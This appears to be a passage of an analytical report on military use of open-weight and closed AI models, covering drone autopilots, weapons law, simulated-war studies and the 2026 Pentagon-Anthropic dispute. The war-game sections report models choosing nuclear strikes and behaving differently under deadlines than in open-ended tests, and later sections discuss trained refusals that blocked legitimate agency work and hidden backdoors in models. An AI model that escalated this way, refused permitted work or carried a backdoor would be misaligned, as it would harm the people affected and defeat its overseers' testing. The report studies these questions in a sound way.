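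Armed groups didn't need open software to start using drones. Islamic State dropped small bombs from shop-bought drones in Iraq and Syria in 2016 and 2017. Many of the drones came from DJI, a Chinese company with proprietary software. In 2017 DJI issued an update that stopped its drones from flying over parts of the region. It suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but the two armies kept getting its drones through other sellers. A closed supplier can therefore make misuse harder, though DJI's experience suggests the effect is modest. ArduPilot's maintainers can't do this.

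Onboard guidance could matter more than an autopilot. Airports and military bases often rely on jamming to stop small drones, but jamming the pilot's signal doesn't stop a drone that can steer by its camera. A published image model might help a capable group build such a drone. The marginal risk of publishing one is hard to estimate, because older detectors are already public and some commercial drones can follow a person or car without extra software.

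Published models also help indiscriminate attackers more than careful ones. An ordinary detector can find people and trucks, but it has no category for "enemy soldier". A government that wants to obey the law has to collect suitable pictures, retrain the model and test it, while a group that doesn't care whom it kills can skip those steps.

### What the maintainers want

ArduPilot's developers say they want people to use it for peaceful purposes, and their code of conduct asks them not to knowingly support turning ArduPilot vehicles into weapons. 404 Media described ArduPilot's original creators as in awe of the Ukrainian attack, so the project's limits on what it will help with may not reflect how some people connected with it feel about Ukraine.

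ArduPilot's developers can refuse to answer a weapon-maker's questions or to accept its code, but they can't stop it from using the software. ArduPilot is released under the GNU General Public License, which allows anyone to run it for any purpose. A ban on weapons would conflict with that licence, and changing the licence would require agreement from a very large number of contributors. Even if they agreed, everyone could keep using the old version on the old terms. Meta did prohibit military use of Llama, but it could not enforce the ban against the PLA.

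ArduPilot's licence could help with oversight in one way, by requiring anyone who passes on a modified copy to make the modified source code available to recipients. A company that sells the software to an army therefore has to let the army see its changes. But an army that modifies ArduPilot for its own use doesn't have to show its changes to anyone else. PX4's looser licence lets a company keep its changes private even from customers.

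Joseph Redmon, the creator of YOLO, announced in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military applications and its effect on privacy. He had little control over what others did with his work, and they continued to develop YOLO without him.

### Article 36 reviews

Under international law, a state is responsible for the weapons it uses, regardless of who wrote their software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it has its own policy of reviewing weapons.

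Each state carries out its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them, and no international inspector checks them. The reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For a drone that recognises targets, this depends partly on how the software behaves where the army plans to use it.

Titus and Conn's *The CELL approach* describes how an expert group on autonomous weapons dealt with this problem. Military and legal experts told the group that commanders and operators must be able to foresee whether an attack's effects would be lawful. Designers therefore had to understand the real conditions of use much earlier, and engineers could then say what testing and monitoring were feasible.

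Having the weights helps with such a review because reviewers can use secret footage to test the exact version they approve. A closed supplier could also provide a copy under contract, so publishing the weights matters most to states too small to get such a contract.

The reviewers also have to assess more than the published weights. They need to test the retrained model with the actual camera, tracking software and warhead, and ordinary tests can still miss a deliberate backdoor. If a workshop changes the model after the review, the state may need to review it again, particularly if the change affects which targets the drone attacks.

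Weapons reviewers are under strong pressure to work faster. In September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo calling for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo doesn't apply to attack drones in general. If a similar rule did, officials would have to decide whether retraining an image model counts as a material change, and it probably should.

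States have not agreed on more detailed rules for autonomous weapons. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), which summarises *Washington Post* reporting based on unnamed sources, says that American and Russian diplomats weakened a UN draft in September 2026 by removing requirements that such weapons work predictably and reliably and that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike. In November, states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but did not agree to make it legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted this outcome and still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

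### US Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that weapons perform reliably under realistic conditions. According to Gallego, weapons must also function as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow for termination and resist manipulation by an enemy.

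Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, which DoD ManTech describes as an addition to the usual tests and reviews. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, including semi-autonomous weapons, which only attack targets that an operator has selected. A drone that follows a tank selected by its pilot would normally count as semi-autonomous, so many of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine probably wouldn't need senior approval under American rules.

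The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, as Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) emphasised. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies it. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, but officials declined to discuss particular weapons after the 2023 revision.

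The policy may soon change. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. The new version had not appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI. A Senate committee has approved its own rules for autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls their chances of becoming law uncertain.

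People disagree about how much the new directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the current definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would define an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even when that software isn't on the drone. An open-weight image model on a headquarters computer could then need the same review as one inside a drone.

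Publishing weights would make it easier to test reliability, which the directive requires. But the directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable data sources and design procedures, and weights without training data don't provide these. Openness also has no effect on whether an operator can call off a drone after jamming has cut its radio link. Designers have to address this by limiting where and for how long the drone may continue by itself.

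Publication also doesn't ensure that anyone monitors the weapon after it enters service. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from six had identified risks in operational use, and officials from three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole programme, and some were at an early stage. But a model that passed a careful review can still start to fail when it encounters new camouflage or a different kind of vehicle, and an army that isn't monitoring its drones may not notice.

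## Open and closed models in simulated wars

A model that advises a commander in a crisis is harder to test than a drone's detector, which an army can check against labelled photographs. Experts may disagree about the right advice, and researchers can't test it by starting a war. They have therefore put language models into simulated crises and recorded how often the models choose force. Three of these studies help show whether open-weight models give more dangerous advice than closed ones.

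### Eight nations and five models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, the model wrote out its private reasoning, then chose from 27 actions ranging from trade agreements and disarmament to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers didn't tell the models that the world was simulated. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

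To measure escalation, they sorted the actions into six levels and gave level x a weight of 2^x − 4. De-escalation counts −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. A nation's score for a turn is the sum of its actions' weights, so five acts of non-violent escalation count as much as one nuclear strike. The results below are from the simulations that began with an invasion.

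| Model | Weights | Average score | Violent share of actions | Nuclear share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 11.83 | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 21.88 | 0.55% | 0.13% |
| Claude 2.0 | Closed | 6.67 | 0.26% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat (70 billion weights) | Open-weight | 5.51 | 4.81% | 0.18% |
| GPT-4-Base | Closed | 20.00 | 6.36% | 7.09% |

Llama 2, the only open-weight model, had the lowest average score but a far larger share of violent actions than GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Claude. Its score could still be low because it did much less on each turn, which left fewer hostile moves to add up. The published counts imply about 225 actions per simulation, compared with about 710 for GPT-4. Both critics and supporters of open weights could cite these results, but the violent share seems more worrying for a military adviser. Llama 2 took four nuclear actions in ten simulations and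 GPT-3.5 took seven, which is too few to rank the models.

The largest difference in the table is between two closed models, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that uses human ratings to teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, while GPT-4 took none. It justified one strike by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base could take in less text, so the researchers had to leave out the history of past actions. Still, the later training seems to have mattered much more than whether the developer published the weights.

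Rivera and colleagues treat GPT-4-Base as a warning about models that have had their safety training removed, which is easiest to do with open weights. The concern is reasonable, but a chatbot that no longer refuses requests isn't necessarily the same as a base model, because it may keep most of what it learned about following instructions and weighing consequences. Testing this would require running the same open-weight model in the same simulated crisis before and after removing its refusals.

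None of the five models de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns, and all of them built up their armed forces. People in similar war games tend to be more cautious. The researchers suggest the models may have escalated because they learned from academic writing that focuses on how conflicts escalate, but they didn't test this.

### Four hundred foreign-policy questions

A later study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), included more open-weight models, and its questions were closer to requests for advice. CSIS built the test with Scale AI, an American AI company. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers inserted different countries into the scenarios, producing 66,473 questions. The model had to answer each one with a single letter.

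One study tested four open-weight models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). When the only options were to use force or not, Qwen2, the smaller Llama and Gemini chose force more than 40% of the time, while GPT-4o and Claude did so about 15% of the time. The larger Llama and Mixtral escalated about as much as Claude, with no statistically significant difference. Both the open and closed groups included cautious and aggressive models.

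When the models were given a third option, Gemini mostly switched from using force to threatening it, while Qwen2 and the smaller Llama remained the most likely to attack. The models differed less on other subjects. Claude, the most cooperative closed model, chose the cooperative answer 91.72% of the time, and Qwen2, the most cooperative open model, chose it 90.69% of the time.

The models also gave different advice to different countries. In the questions with two options, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. Qwen2, a Chinese model, was also the most likely to recommend force to China, so its advice to the United States more plausibly reflects a general tendency to escalate than deliberately reckless advice given out of national loyalty.

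Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions have no objectively correct answers. A model that often chooses force deserves close scrutiny, but advising restraint in every crisis, even when an ally is under attack, could also be a serious fault.

### Comparing Llama with GPT-4o

In this benchmark, the smaller Llama chose force in over 40% of the two-option questions, compared with about 15% for GPT-4o. The researchers found this gap of at least 25 percentage points or so statistically significant. But gaps of about the same size also appear among the open-weight models and among the closed ones, so this comparison alone doesn't show that open-weight models are more aggressive.

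| Comparison | Weights | Approximate gap in choosing force |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o | One open-weight, one closed | 25 points or more |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o | Both closed | 25 points or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Both open-weight | 26 points, in the three-option questions |

The last comparison is the most informative. Meta made both Llamas and published them together, and the researchers tested them in the same way. They differ mainly in size, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. If two open models of different sizes can be 26 points apart, the gap between the small Llama and GPT-4o may have nothing to do with openness. OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's size, so nobody outside the company can correct for it.

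The two models also came out at different times, and their developers trained them on different data with different human ratings. The researchers used the same prompts but tested open-weight and closed models differently. They forced the open-weight models to pick a listed letter and took the most probable letter as the answer. They ran the closed models five times, averaged the results and interpreted unclear answers by hand. On the two-option questions about force, only the three closed models refused to answer, at most just over 4% of the time, and the forced choice may explain why the open-weight ones didn't. Rivera and colleagues had a similar problem, because they ran Llama 2 at a lower temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are) than the other models.

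A larger study that matched models by size, date and general ability might find that open-weight models tend to be more aggressive than closed ones, perhaps because companies spend less on safety training for them. But publishing the weights could not itself cause the difference. If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights tomorrow, the model would give the same answers as before, but anyone who downloaded the weights could alter it.

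### Nuclear crises in 2026

More recent models also escalate in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three closed models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

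| How far the model went | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so Gemini's 7% is a single case. GPT-5.2's two cases were accidents, because the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate mistakes in war. Gemini was therefore the only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war.

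GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have judged it the safest of the three models. The deadlines came with particular storylines, so Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

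He was also struck that no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The rules probably explain part of this. The side that took the more extreme action on a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game, so restraint usually lost. The study is good evidence that these models will cross the nuclear threshold when a game rewards it, but much weaker evidence about how readily they would recommend doing so in a real crisis.

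All three models Payne tested are closed, so the results can't show whether open-weight models are better or worse. The older benchmark doesn't settle this for current models either, because its results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, both from 2024, may not apply to models such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

Payne suspects that training with human ratings made GPT-5.2 more restrained, but he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this without details of the training. Open weights would help researchers test whether such training has this effect. Alibaba and some other developers have published versions of a model from before and after this stage of training, so a researcher could run both through the same simulated crisis.

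### Running the same test again

The clearest advantage of open weights in this research is that the tested model stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies change their hosted models, sometimes without announcing it, and eventually withdraw them. It cites a test of recognising prime numbers in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores shifted by as much as 60% within three months in 2023. When the paper was written, OpenAI was offering three versions of GPT-4o under the same name. Jensen and colleagues gave the date of their closed-model tests, 13 December 2024, but named the model only as GPT-4o.

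Once a developer withdraws a closed model, researchers can no longer check old results by rerunning the experiments that used it. Anyone can still run Llama 2, but OpenAI has withdrawn the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 that Michaelov and colleagues discuss. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to describe the consequences of each turn in every simulation, including those with Llama 2, so even their Llama 2 results probably can't be repeated exactly.

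A stored copy of a model can help armies, as well as researchers, find out why test results changed. Suppose a defence ministry tests a hosted AI adviser in January and again in March, and the second test produces twice as many recommendations to attack. The supplier may have updated the model, or the ministry's staff may have changed its instructions. With a stored copy of the January version, the ministry could run the old model with the new instructions to find out which change was responsible.

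Open weights also let a tester see the probability a model gives to every possible answer. Most hosted services reveal only the answer, or a few of the most likely alternatives. This matters for rare, disastrous choices. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ordering a nuclear strike at a given point in a crisis, ten runs from that point will show no strike 99% of the time, but a tester with the weights can read the probability directly. This is harder with models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability depends on the reasoning and the tester has to try many versions of it.

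A fixed set of weights doesn't guarantee identical results, because different chips, software and numerical precision can also change a model's answers. To repeat a study, other researchers also need the test. Payne published his code and results, but Jensen and colleagues kept most of their questions private so that future models couldn't learn the answers in training. A stored copy of an old open-weight model is useful here because it can't have trained on a test published later.

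Supporters of closed models can reply that suppliers could also keep a version fixed. Michaelov and colleagues agree that this would work in principle if a company let customers choose an exact version, kept it available for a reasonable time and gave some assurance that it hadn't changed. They knew of no company that did all three, but they were writing about hosted models. A supplier can also install a fixed copy on a ministry's own network, which gives the ministry nearly the same stability as a downloaded model.

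Outside researchers still couldn't repeat the ministry's tests on that copy. They could test the public version, but a hosted product often includes hidden instructions and filters that the installed copy may not have. They would have the same problem with an open-weight model that an army has fine-tuned in secret.

### From a simulation to a headquarters

The models in Rivera's and Payne's simulations made decisions alone, whereas a decision-support system advises an officer. The CSIS benchmark is closer to decision support, but its single-letter answers leave out most of what an officer would want to know. In one scenario, South Korea had to decide how to respond to signs that Brazil was mobilising. A closed model proposed a fourth option of its own, which combined renewed diplomacy with defensive preparations, and added that it would choose a threat if it had to pick from the list. The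 researchers recorded the answer as a threat, although a commander would have read the diplomatic advice first.

Officers can also reject bad advice, and how often they do may depend on how much they trust the model. Suppose one model wrongly recommends force in 40 crises out of 100 and another does so in 15. If officers distrust the first model and reject nine-tenths of its bad recommendations, they still follow four. If they trust the second and reject only half, they follow seven or eight, so the model that looked safer in testing causes more harm. None of the three studies measured how officers respond. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to approve a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge.

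It is also unclear how the models compare with people. Payne cites earlier work in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Jensen and colleagues cite a war game in which AI didn't necessarily lead to escalation, and they suggest giving their own questions to human experts as a next step.

The simulations are most useful for finding conditions that change a model's advice. They can't predict how often a fielded system will recommend an attack, but they suggest tests a defence ministry could run. It could run the same crisis with and without a deadline, swap the countries' names, and add or remove a middle option. It could then compare the decisions of officers who see the model's advice with those of officers who don't. The ministry would need to keep the model fixed during these trials and repeat them after any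 update or fine-tuning.

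## Claude's restrictions and the Pentagon

A defence ministry that runs a fixed copy of a closed model still depends on the supplier for the next version, and usually needs its permission for particular uses. In 2026 this dependence led to a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified American networks. Anthropic refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. This seems to be a strong argument for open weights, because an army that downloads a model doesn't have to negotiate with anyone.

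### From a contract to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which ruled on part of the dispute. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. The Claude Gov usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

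That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

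Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He objected to mass surveillance partly on technical grounds, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic added that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

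Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the Pentagon. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

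The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

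### Contracts, refusals and remote access

In its complaints, the Pentagon mixed together three kinds of control a supplier can have over a model. The evidence in the California case shows how much of each kind Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

| Kind of control | How it works | What Anthropic had | How the Pentagon could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | Two prohibitions, with no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model | Negotiate other terms or change supplier |
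| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline some requests, so the limit is in the weights | Some safety training, which stayed in the installed copy | Test for refusals before installation, and ask for a version that refuses less |
| Remote access | The supplier watches, changes or shuts down the model over a network | None | Run the model on its own network |

The public version of Claude also has safeguards that check for harmful use and can sometimes intervene. According to Judge Lin's order, Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't affect the model's answers, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. An installed copy stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies first test each new model with prompts that imitate real uses, and the Pentagon then decides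 whether to install it.

Anthropic told the court that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment. Axios reported that the company made the same argument to an appeals court in Washington and denied having any "kill switch". These statements came from Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government produced no evidence to contradict the statements and eventually stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed copy.

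Trained refusals were a more realistic worry. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the public version rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with Anthropic's response. But the agency needed Anthropic's help to do legitimate work. It could have tried to retrain an open-weight model itself to remove the refusals, though it would then have had to check what else the retraining had changed.

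These controls would affect a military operation very differently. If an officer asked an installed model to rank targets during an attack and the contract forbade this, the model would still answer, and any legal dispute would come later. A remote shutdown would stop the model for everyone at once. A trained refusal might block the officer's request but allow the same request in slightly different words, as happened when American government testers gave hacking tasks to GLM-5.2. This makes trained refusals hard to plan for, even when the supplier has no access to the installed copy.

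### The government's remaining reasons for distrust

In a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He told the court on 17 March that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do something like this. In another statement a week later, he did not repeat the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model by training it to misbehave in ways that suited the company's moral and political views.

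That argument was technically stronger than the one about a remote switch. The Pentagon's tests could miss a hidden backdoor for the same reason that 30,000 clean trials could miss a secret pattern on a tank. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its testing would miss such a fault, but the government could have cited the research on backdoors.

But this argument applies to every supplier, including the developers of open-weight models. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had become untrustworthy.

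Michael gave two examples of conduct that might justify this view. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

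If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the Pentagon had a fair complaint about the proposed contract, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But a commander who didn't call could still have used the installed copy, unless its training made it refuse. The example is therefore a much better reason to change the contract or the supplier than to fear sabotage.

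The government also kept working with Anthropic. Officials discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. It is hard to believe that officials who seriously expected sabotage would have kept using the company's models. They might have done so if they found Claude useful, could not replace it quickly and disliked depending on the company.

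### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the laws behind the designations have different rules on where to file a challenge. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that a challenge under the broader procurement law goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit was therefore not reviewing Judge Lin's decision when it reached a different result.

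| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
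| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation |

Judge Lin held that § 3252 covered covert sabotage, not a company openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth also failed to explain to Congress why milder measures would not have worked. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting mainly to make a public example of a critic. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

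The D.C. Circuit was interpreting looser wording. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, within the meaning of § 4713, by training restrictions into it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's definition of "manipulate" as to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" something. On this reading, whether the law applies depends on what Anthropic does to the product, regardless of motive.

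In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the court relied on Anthropic's control over training, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals that the company had since resolved.

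The majority was right that training gives a supplier a kind of control that a contract doesn't. A customer can ignore a contract in an emergency, but can't override a model's training by arguing with it. However, the ruling defines manipulation so broadly that meeting the definition is little evidence that a product is dangerous. Every chatbot developer trains its model to do some things and avoid others. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, is also trained to refuse some requests. The National Law Review points out that the same reasoning could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

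Judge Karen Henderson dissented for much the same reason. She thought Congress had written the law to stop hostile, deceptive acts, and that the majority had left contractors to either accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agreed with her.

The rulings conflict less on Anthropic's intent than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but held that § 4713 didn't require one. The judges did disagree about why the government had acted. Lin concluded from its continued negotiations with Anthropic that officials didn't truly fear the company, while the D.C. Circuit saw the negotiations as a sign that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

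One valid designation is enough for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though the California ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider measures. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

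### An unreliable weapon or an unfit model

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Even a supplier with good intentions can create this uncertainty. An army can't safely build a defence system around a model if it doesn't know whether the model will work when an attack begins.

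A clear limit announced in advance causes less trouble than an unpredictable one. If an army knows that it can't use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, it can use something else for those. Cases near the boundary are harder. Suppose a system uses Claude to identify incoming missiles and fires unless an officer objects within five seconds. The supplier and the army might disagree about whether that is fully autonomous, and they should settle the question well before an attack.

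Public descriptions of the limits have made this harder. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two prohibitions Anthropic insisted on keeping in the negotiations. He may have meant the stricter ordinary commercial terms, but a company deciding whether Claude is safe to build into a defence product would need to know which he meant.

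Anthropic's defenders can compare its limits to a manufacturer's warning not to run an engine above a certain temperature. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Suppliers do often know things about their models that customers don't. Claude Sonnet 4's readiness to use nuclear weapons in Payne's simulated crises is also some outside evidence for caution, although those games tested strategy rather than the ability to identify a target.

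The comparison works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic would object to Claude searching millions of Americans' records even if Claude were capable of it. A company may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong, but the refusal isn't a warning that the product will fail.

Even for weapons, the warning would be stronger if it included the figures an army would want, such as how often Claude misidentifies a target under stated conditions and what result would persuade Anthropic to lift the prohibition. The Pentagon could also measure the error rate itself, since its policy on autonomous weapons already requires testing. A supplier's prohibition is most useful as a second safeguard in case officials rush or skip those tests.

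One possible compromise would be a contract that requires the supplier to disclose every serious weakness it knows of, lets the military decide how to use the model, and allows the supplier to leave after a fixed notice period. This would address most of the reliability problem for both sides, but it would not satisfy a supplier that considers a use wrong however well the model performs.

The designation may also discourage suppliers from giving warnings. Judge Lin cites a submission by 38 employees of major AI companies who said the government's actions threatened open debate about the technology's dangers. If a company expects to lose its government business for saying a model isn't ready, it has good reason to keep quiet, and soldiers may then discover the weakness themselves.

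### The request to OpenAI

The Pentagon can also ask a company to build a closed model that rarely refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) presents contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In one of them, an updated agreement with OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years.

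The documents are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but they don't establish whether OpenAI accepted it or what OpenAI delivered. A separate document signed by both parties on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of the contract with the same number as the one containing the clause. OpenAI says that the published version was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract doesn't include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, but a few hours later told The Intercept to disregard this.

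The phrase is also vague. A refusal rate depends on the requests in the test, so a model that refuses 1% of ordinary office tasks might still refuse half of all questions about targets. A low rate isn't enough to make a model reliable either, because a model that never refuses will answer questions it can't answer well. A sensible contract would measure wrong answers as well as refusals.

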